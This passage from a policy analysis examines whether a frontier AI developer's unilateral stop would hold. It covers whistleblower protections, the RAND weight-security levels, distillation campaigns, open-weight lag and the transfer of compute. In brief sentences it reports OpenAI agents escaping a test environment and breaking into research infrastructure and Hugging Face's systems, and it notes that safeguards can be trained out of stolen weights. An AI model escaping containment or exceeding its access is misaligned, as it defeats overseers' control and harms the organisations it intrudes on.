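People who leave to warn the public face a greater threat from confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, which California does not ban outright. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports. Employees who raise concerns may also risk being fired. In June 2026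 a former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Whistleblowers have some legal protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, employees may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Since January 2026, California has also barred frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. In Britain, a contract cannot stop an employee from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and these protections mostly cover reports to officials rather than to newspapers. A researcher who publishes technical details to show that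 a model is dangerous could still face a trade secret claim.

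## Keeping model weights from being copied

A court can punish someone who steals a company's model weights, but it cannot recover every copy. A company that stops developing AI therefore depends on its own security to keep others from using the models it has already trained. This applies only to weights it has kept private, since anyone can download a published model.

### Why weights are easy to move

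The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. Frontier developers rarely disclose the size of their private models, but even a file several times larger would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres, can transfer a terabyte in under 15 minutes. Copying leaves the original intact, so the owner may not notice a theft.

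Running a stolen model takes a few chips instead of the tens of thousands used to train it. A model can run wherever its weights fit into the chips' memory, and a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, compares the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with the cost of running a frontier model, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

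Developing and running a model also creates many copies of its weights. Developers save intermediate versions, and many groups of chips hold the weights at the same time during training. After training, every data centre that serves the model needs a copy, including those of cloud companies. Strong protection for the final version is of little use if a nearly identical one sits on a less secure server.

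RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

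| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Standard commercial security products and limits on staff access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on monitored servers, and outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and company insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, and two independent layers of security |
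| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave and protects weights during use, and four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervised access for everyone, and eight layers |

The same country can be an attacker at level 4 or level 5, depending on how much it wants the weights. Leading states can mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but they reserve their best people and tools for a handful of targets, which might well include the weights of the world's most capable model.

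The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels. For the highest two, some thought the level 3 defences would stop everyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered a limit that small unnecessary or unworkable.

Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If a server could send out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take nearly four months. Some thought such limits would work well at little cost, while others expected them to fail and to disrupt legitimate use. The disruption depends on how many people use the model. If a billion users each received 1,000 words a day, the company would send out about six terabytes of text a day, several times the size of the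 weights. A model that only a few researchers use could have a much tighter limit.

In 2024 RAND wrote that no developer could yet achieve security level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in May 2026, sets out requirements for data centres at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data centre for running models, which engineers could build today from proven technology. The design relies partly on connections that carry data in only one direction. But its software would be fixed, and few people could enter the building. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

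### Where developers stand in 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with security reviews (summarised in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at that level can keep out most criminals but not skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said this was "well below what you need" against a state such as China.

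Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outsiders could misjudge whether a company is slightly above or below level 3, but Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about states in its own August risk report. It described state attackers who use newly discovered software flaws, and sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. The company is investing heavily in security, which was one of its reasons for delaying its next pre-training run.

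Developers may also have to guard against their own models. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

### Distillation as a partial copy

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without obtaining its weights. It only has to send the model many questions and tasks and train its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most US developers forbid competitors from distilling their models, but a competitor's questions can look much like an ordinary customer's.

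Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). One campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges, about nine times the three developers' combined total in February.

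Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory that month. They named six companies that had distilled American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In 2025, for example, Alibaba and MiniMax used answers from Claude and other models to make their own models better at programming. Moonshot later trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it considerably shortens development and lowers its cost.

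Nobody has published figures that show how much distillation helps China's AI sector. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured this. Some details of the agencies' account are also doubtful. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until late September 2025.

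Distillation transfers how a model behaves on the kinds of task that the rival asks about. The companies mostly sought skill in reasoning, programming and using software tools. Distillation does not transfer the weights or the methods that produced them, and abilities that the rival never tests may not carry over. The rival also needs a capable model of its own to start from. The agencies describe billions of tokens of copied data, a small fraction of the 15.1 trillion on which the K2 Team pre-trained its largest model. The rival still has to do its own pre-training, but a small amount of very good data can matter a great deal in post-training, so the agencies may be right about the copied data's importance.

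Safeguards are also unlikely to carry over when a rival distills only a model's skills, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors how customers use it, but the rival gets neither protection unless it builds its own. Anthropic gives the example of Zhipu, also called Z.AI, which it says distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models.

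Developers can make distillation harder. In October Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that these safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It is especially useful to a rival because it shows the steps as well as the result. Distillers may find ways around the safeguards, and collecting 90% less data does not necessarily mean they learn 90% less.

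This matters for a unilateral stop because a company that halts training but keeps selling its models still lets rivals learn from them. Suppose half of what the follower learns in Gan's 12-month example comes from distillation. If the leader ended all access to its models on the day it halted, and the follower had no other way to distil them, the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 16. The leader would also lose its revenue from those models. It could avoid much of that loss by withholding only its newest model, which rivals then could not distil.

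### What a thief gains

A thief who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can run it without the developer's monitoring. Further training can also stop it from refusing dangerous requests. But the thief does not get the team that built it. The knowledge needed to build a better model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains, so nobody can take it all in one file. The thief also needs enough chips to train the next model.

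In Gan's example, the leading country halts when the follower is six months behind. If the follower stole the leader's best model on the first day, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to zero. With nothing left to learn from the leader, it would have to rely on its own research, which supplied only a fifth of its earlier progress. After a year, it would be past the leader's level by about as much as it used to advance in 2.4 months. Without the halt, the leader would have advanced by 12 months' worth in that year. The theft would therefore eliminate the lead, but most of the delay at the frontier would remain.

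A follower that stole a model could improve on it much faster if the model were good at AI research. In this example, doubling the speed of the follower's research would give it nearly five months' worth of progress in the year instead of 2.4. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could improve AI methods quickly just by running, without a large new training run. They would still need chips for their experiments, and a follower with few chips could run fewer copies. But a thief would need the original team less as models got better at research.

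Whether theft defeats a stop also depends on why the company stopped. If it feared what its next model might do, a thief who cannot build that model does limited damage to its plan. If it stopped because its current model was already too dangerous to release, the theft may defeat the whole purpose. A criminal group that could never have trained such a model might still be able to run it and cause harm without improving it.

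Theft between frontier developers is probably a smaller concern than hiring. American rivals are only a few months apart, so stolen weights would gain them little time, and using the weights would risk lawsuits and prosecution. A foreign government is further behind, has less to fear from American courts, and is the kind of attacker that level 3 security cannot reliably stop.

### Why a company cannot prove that it deleted a model

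A company worried about theft could delete its most dangerous model, which would remove that risk if it deleted every copy. But other companies and governments would have to trust that it had done so. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

Inspectors can watch a company erase a drive, but they cannot see whether other copies exist. Even if the company had kept tamper-proof records throughout training, showing every machine that ever held the weights, someone might have extracted the weights from the hardware without leaving a record. The company could do this more easily than an outside thief, since it controls the buildings and the machines. A spy might also have copied the weights before the inspectors arrived, in which case the company could sincerely but mistakenly believe that it had deleted every copy.

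Barnett thinks that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for attempts to move the weights. They would need to continue even after the developer deleted the weights, and even constant monitoring could not rule out an earlier theft. Governments would also have to watch much smaller groups of chips than those needed for training, since a few chips could run a hidden copy.

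A company can therefore make a stop more convincing by stopping before it trains such a model. It is much easier for outsiders to check whether a large training cluster is running than whether a finished file still exists. If the company stops later, rivals may suspect that it is still using the model in secret, and modeling by Fudenberg and Koh suggests that such doubts can keep a race going.

Deleting the weights also means that the company can no longer study the model to learn how to make it safer, and that it would have to pay for training again if it resumed. It could instead keep one encrypted copy offline and divide the key among several people, so that none of them could open the file alone. This protects well against theft but does even less than deletion to reassure rivals, because the company openly keeps the ability to restart.

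### Guarding the weights after a stop

A pause can make some of this work easier. The main difficulty with level 5 is protecting weights that customers use every day. RAND recommends keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production, and a company that has not released its newest model can do this without losing customers. Keeping software fixed is also easier when the company is not changing its models every few weeks. Older models that it still sells would need protection while online.

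But a pause can also make employees a greater threat. Disgruntled staff are among the attackers that level 3 should stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic may not fully meet that level. Researchers who oppose the pause or plan to join a rival have more reason to take the weights. A company could reduce this risk by limiting access to the newest model before it announces the pause. It would also have to keep its security team, whom other employers may want as much as they want its researchers.

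How long a company needs to protect a model's weights depends on what it is trying to prevent. The weights stop being useful to rival developers once those rivals have better models, which might take only a few months. Criminals could use them to do harm for much longer, at least until people fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

Closing the company would make the weights harder to protect. The security staff would leave, the contracts with cloud providers would end, and there might be nobody with the money or authority to guard the remaining copies. If the company were bankrupt, whoever wound it up would normally have to raise as much as possible for its creditors, and the weights could be among its most valuable property. Export rules might block some foreign buyers, but a domestic rival could bid. A company that wanted its work to end would have to delete the weights, or give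 them to an institution with security at least as good as its own, before dismissing the engineers who know where all the copies are.

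## Published models and methods

Some developers publish their model weights. If a company that keeps its models private stops its work, everyone else still has the best published model and can keep improving it.

### What developers publish and what they keep back

An open-weight release contains the weights, the code needed to run them and a licence. Some developers add an account of how they built the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a technical report, software that speeds up the model's calculations and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot explained less about the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed on 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report.

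Developers usually withhold the training data, the training code and the record of failed experiments. The K2 Team, which published nearly everything, is an exception. Without the data and code, outsiders cannot repeat the training or check what the model learned from, but they can train a published model further. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro this way, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training. Another company with enough chips, data and skilled staff could have started from the same published K3 weights and skipped most of the pre-training.

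K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even the compressed version is too big for a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Few individuals own enough hardware to run the model, but a company can rent it.

### Why nobody can recall a release

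In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which users download in pieces from one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites but could not reach the people who already had the files. Within two weeks of the leak, programmers had the smallest model running on a laptop, and a Stanford team had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls it the first open model to approach the frontier.

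Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading if the developer had shared them only with a limited group, but he thinks checking for further copies would be extremely difficult. Meta released LLaMA to a limited group, and the weights leaked about a week later.

A developer that chooses to publish a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw a model. A developer that publishes them permanently loses these options, and users can often train away the model's safeguards, as a thief could. Licences offer little help. For example, Moonshot's licence for its earlier K2 model required very large businesses to display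 the model's name (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). A court could enforce that term against a known company but hardly against an anonymous criminal.

### How far behind the best open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the time since a closed model first scored as well as the best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

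Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in the first five months of 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Different methods can also give very different results for the same model. *DeepSeek-V4* introduced V4 Pro, which at least three groups have compared with closed models. The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index of published benchmarks. AISI tested V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of those benchmarks had questions that developers could not have trained on.

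| Measurement of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 |
| Short hacking tasks, by AISI | 5 |
| Simulated network attacks, by AISI | More than 7 |
| Nine benchmarks, by CAISI | About 8 |

### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Public benchmarks probably make followers' lag look too short. Developers know what these tests contain and can train for similar tasks, and distillation helps most with the skills a follower chooses to copy. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on one widely used index. But it came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for real tasks. 问舟 explains that the ranking draws on signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands.

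A model can also score well overall and still be weak in one area. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, where leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Closed developers may also have reached a given score months earlier with unreleased models.

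Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI did not tune its methods to get the best results from open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Publishers can also have better models than the ones they have released. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro 12 days before publishing the weights, so the company itself was only about 52 days behind by Raschka's measure. Moonshot also reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it, according to Maier, so tests of the published version may understate what the company can build.

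A lag of four months means open models have reached the level closed models had four months ago. They may need more than four months to reach the level closed models have today, especially after an unusually large advance. AISI saw such advances in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and warned that its results could not be used to predict when open models would match those two.

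### A floor under everyone else

Published models set a minimum level of capability that remains available to everyone else when a developer stops. If every closed developer had halted on 3 December 2026, anyone able to rent a few servers could still have used a model that scored as well as the best closed model of early September. A company cannot lower that level by stopping, and it may have helped to raise it if it has published models of its own.

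The floor rises only while at least one developer keeps publishing better models. Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind the Chinese model K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and Amazon kept to its recent pace, the floor would stop rising for roughly three months and then resume.

The capability floor set by published models has been rising quickly. K3 matched the closed frontier of late April. K3.1 Pro, published 100 days later, matched the closed frontier of early September, so published models covered 131 days of frontier progress in 100 days. However, some of this progress came from the leading developers, including through distillation, so the floor would probably rise more slowly if they stopped.

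Companies might also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Moonshot had so many customers for K3 that it stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets a company like this spread its model through other people's computing power. A company with plenty of chips and a clear lead would have less need to do that. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 but offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own servers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as mainly an economic question. Governments could also restrict publication, although China's draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public.

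### Papers and secret methods

A published method is as hard to withdraw as a published model, and it can be useful for longer because developers can apply it to every later model. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Frontier companies also still publish efficient ways to train one model across several data centres, which could make a government's stop harder to enforce because someone might use them to avoid a limit on large clusters.

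But developers publish much less about their best models than they used to. OpenAI gave the model's size and the sources of its training data in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, but withheld both in its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. A Stanford-led team scores companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the team had also changed its criteria. For models released in late 2025, Epoch AI's records include estimates of the compute used to train the open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, but none for the closed models Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

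Secrecy may not protect a leading developer's advantage for long. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1 to reason, but in January 2025, 130 days after the first version of o1 came out, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with similar abilities. DeepSeek also described its reinforcement learning method in a paper, so other developers could build a reasoning model without knowing OpenAI's method, which may have been different. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, so the AI company Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct them.

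The more a leader keeps secret, the less its rivals lose when it halts. In Gan's 12-month example, the follower had been getting about 80% of its progress by learning from the leader. With the same six-month lead, the follower would catch up in 8.3 months if that share were 50%, and in 6.7 months if it were 20%. Secrecy can still help the leader by making its lead longer before it halts. A company that stopped and then published everything it knew would give up much of that lead at once.

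### What would happen if everyone published everything

Under some conditions, more publication could slow the race. Developers in Gan's three-developer model slow to the joint pace if they publish every finding immediately, because they then all work from one shared frontier. Its speed depends on z, the average share of compute they devote to capability research. Each developer's expected payoff would be:

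U = e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (Π/N + B)

As before, H is the cumulative hazard, r is the discount rate and N is the number of developers. T(z) is the time until all the developers finish, Π is the prize and B is the value of each developer's existing business.

The proof has two steps. First, when one developer does extra research, all developers finish sooner by the same amount. That developer's chance of winning the prize stays at 1/N, so it has no competitive reason to hurry. Second, its extra research moves the shared frontier only 1/N as far as if all N developers did the same. The time saved and the danger added are therefore both divided by N, which cancels out when the developer weighs one against the other. Each developer therefore accepts another month's delay whenever that month is worth at least r, as under a common rule. The formula gives the same result more directly, because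 U is 1/N of the developers' combined payoff, so whatever is best for one is best for all.

Sharing findings matters, as does removing the contest for the prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed but developers still worked separately, each would devote 0.33% of its compute to research, and the risk of catastrophe would be 12%. With complete publication, each would devote 0.06%, and the risk would be 6%.

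Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start, so part of the contest returns. A developer that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up that research. Foreign rivals can also use published findings, which the model doesn't account for. All three apply in 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights after it started selling the model, and without a technical report. The leading closed developers keep their best models and much of their research private, and their closest foreign rivals are in China.

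The result also requires all the leading developers to publish. If only one did, its rivals could use its findings, keep their own secret and still get ahead. A pause has the same problem. The model considers only the danger of AI escaping human control, so it also omits criminals who misuse published AI systems.

Partial openness might still help, because a head start is worth less to a company if a free model will match its product within three months. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning would cut the share of compute that racing developers use for research from 50% to 8% and lower the risk from 75% to 49%. Nobody knows whether open models have reduced the real advantage of a head start by nearly that much. A company that expects to lose its customers in three months might also hurry to release its next model.

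### The case for openness

Most supporters of open models defend them for reasons other than slowing the race. One of their main arguments is that having the weights lets researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments, while those who rent access depend on what the developer allows. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. The benefit is greater when developers also publish the training data, because outsiders can then investigate where a fault came from.

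Open models also give more people access to AI. A hospital or a small company can run one on its own machines without sending anyone its data, adapt it to its work and rely on it to stay the same. An open model may also be cheaper. At the developers' published prices, one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro completed fewer steps.

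Published models help both defenders and attackers. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a safety researcher, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch AI found some support for Papadatos's view in October 2026. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

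The third argument is that if only a few companies have capable AI, they and their governments can decide who may use it and on what terms. Published weights prevent this because nobody can take them back. However, Krywko reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with open models, called a world dominated by them "a dystopian hellscape". Stopping AI development requires someone to be able to withhold AI from others, and people who fear concentrated power more than accidents or misuse may reasonably prefer that nobody can.

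Papadatos would accept open models in general, but not ones with dangerous capabilities. Moonshot tried something similar when it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the model. Anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough chips can try to train that ability back in.

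## Computing power that can change users

A rival needs chips to use a published method or a new recruit. When a developer stops, rivals may get the chips it was using. How soon this happens depends on who owns the chips and what the contracts allow.

### How developers get their chips

A developer can own its data centres, lease equipment that another company houses and manages, or rent capacity from a cloud company. Epoch AI found that xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since bought xAI, which is now SpaceXAI.

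Anthropic mostly rents from cloud companies, but in autumn 2026 it also began signing leases under its Anthropic Direct programme. Its partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic pays $125.2 billion over five years for the equipment (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). By November, the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, came to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September 2026, or nearly $6 billion a month.

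### Who pays for idle chips

A developer that stops usually has to keep paying for computing power, because large cloud contracts are often "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the chips. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's commitment to its cloud providers is take-or-pay. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. At that rate, leaving its research capacity idle for six weeks would cost about $2.2 billion.

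Anthropic could cover such a bill from sales, which reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter. It could not do so for long if it also stopped selling its models, because its obligations run for years and many customers can leave with little or no notice.

| How the developer holds the chips | Who bears the cost while they are idle | Who can pass them to another user |
|---|---|---|
| Owns them | The developer or its parent company | The owner, at any time |
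| Leases them | The developer, until the lease ends | The developer, if the lease allows it |
| Rents them from a cloud company | The developer, until the contract or notice period ends | The cloud company afterwards, or earlier if both agree |

Standard cloud terms generally forbid customers from reselling capacity without the provider's permission, though large customers negotiate their own terms. When chips are scarce, a provider has good reason to approve a transfer, or to take the capacity back and charge another customer more for it. The developer giving up the capacity then saves money, but a rival may get the chips.

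### The data centre built for xAI

xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to develop its Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of it. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would have them within the month. xAI continued its own work at Colossus 2. A competitor can therefore take over one of the world's largest clusters in a matter of weeks.

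*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told the US securities regulator. By June, their contract had grown to cover about 325,000 chips across both sites, for which Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. After three months, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. At Anthropic's price, an owner that left 100,000 chips idle for a year would give up about $4.6 billion in rent.

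SpaceX told the regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, because it was trying to show that it did not depend on Anthropic, but it has found other customers. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

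In October Anthropic disclosed new terms under which it will pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. There are now two agreements. Neither company can start to cancel one until January 2027, or the other until March 2027. If Anthropic had stopped using all this compute on 5 December 2026, it would still have owed about $12 billion to $18 billion before it could leave both agreements, depending on how the fee divides between them.

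Until the notice periods end, Anthropic could keep these chips from everyone else by paying for them and leaving them idle. After that, SpaceX could take them back even if Anthropic wanted to keep paying. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* quotes Musk hinting that SpaceX might do so. He wrote that the agreement's short term was SpaceX's idea and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back".

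New users cannot always train on the chips they take over. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Chips that train a model together have to wait for the slowest one at each step, so mixing old and new chips leaves the faster ones idle for part of the time. Inference suffers much less because different chips can serve different customers. Anthropic therefore uses the site for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. This can still help training indirectly, because a developer that serves customers on its worse chips can free its better ones for research.

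Software can also slow a transfer. Anthropic spent years building a system that divides its work among chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, so it would probably need time to make good use of Google or Amazon chips that Anthropic gave up, while Google and Amazon could use them immediately.

### Sites that OpenAI turned down

In spring 2026 OpenAI gave up plans for three sites, which other technology companies quickly took. The largest was an extension of its data centre complex in Abilene, Texas. On 7 March Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that Meta was considering the site and that Nvidia was helping with the talks. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that by 27 March Microsoft had taken the site, with plans for two buildings and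 a 900-megawatt power plant.

Google took a site in London, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Nvidia chips in Narvik, Norway, at a site originally meant for OpenAI. But OpenAI will still rent capacity there through Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

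OpenAI had not stopped developing AI in any of these cases, and it said it was moving the capacity planned for Abilene elsewhere. The Abilene buildings had not been built yet, so Microsoft gained future capacity rather than chips it could use that month. If Microsoft would otherwise have built the same capacity at another site, Abilene did not increase its total, and the leakage rate for that compute would be zero.

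During a shortage, a company that cannot get enough chips will add any that another company gives up to those it already has. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for the text and code AI models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that the contract requires Nvidia to buy, until 2032, any capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave's customers don't use.

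### Who owns and who uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, mainly because it designs its own chips.

Epoch AI also estimated how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025. It expressed the totals as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing speed.

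| Developer | Best estimate, in millions of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These figures give a rough upper limit on what rivals could gain from a stop. If the other four had taken all of Anthropic's compute, their combined compute would have risen by 24%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, they would have worked about 11% faster. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, a pace of about 24% every two months.

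The real gain would probably be smaller, because Epoch AI thinks most AI compute does not go to frontier developers. Banks, online shops and smaller AI companies would also bid for the released chips. But Epoch AI also expects the largest developers to use a growing share of the world's chips. If they come to use most of the chips, each could grow only as fast as factories make new ones or other users give theirs up, and each would gain more if a rival stopped.

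### What a cloud provider or chip maker could stop

Computing power changes users easily because a chip works the same way for whoever controls it. It is also easier to see and count than talent or model weights. A researcher's knowledge has no obvious unit, and copying a file leaves the original in place, but OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI was able to estimate developers' computing power from outside using power figures, financial filings and studies of individual data centres.

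*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments limit AI through compute because nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be, while anyone who controls a cluster can count the operations it performs. But counting a company's chips is easier than finding out what it does with them. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is so wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else.

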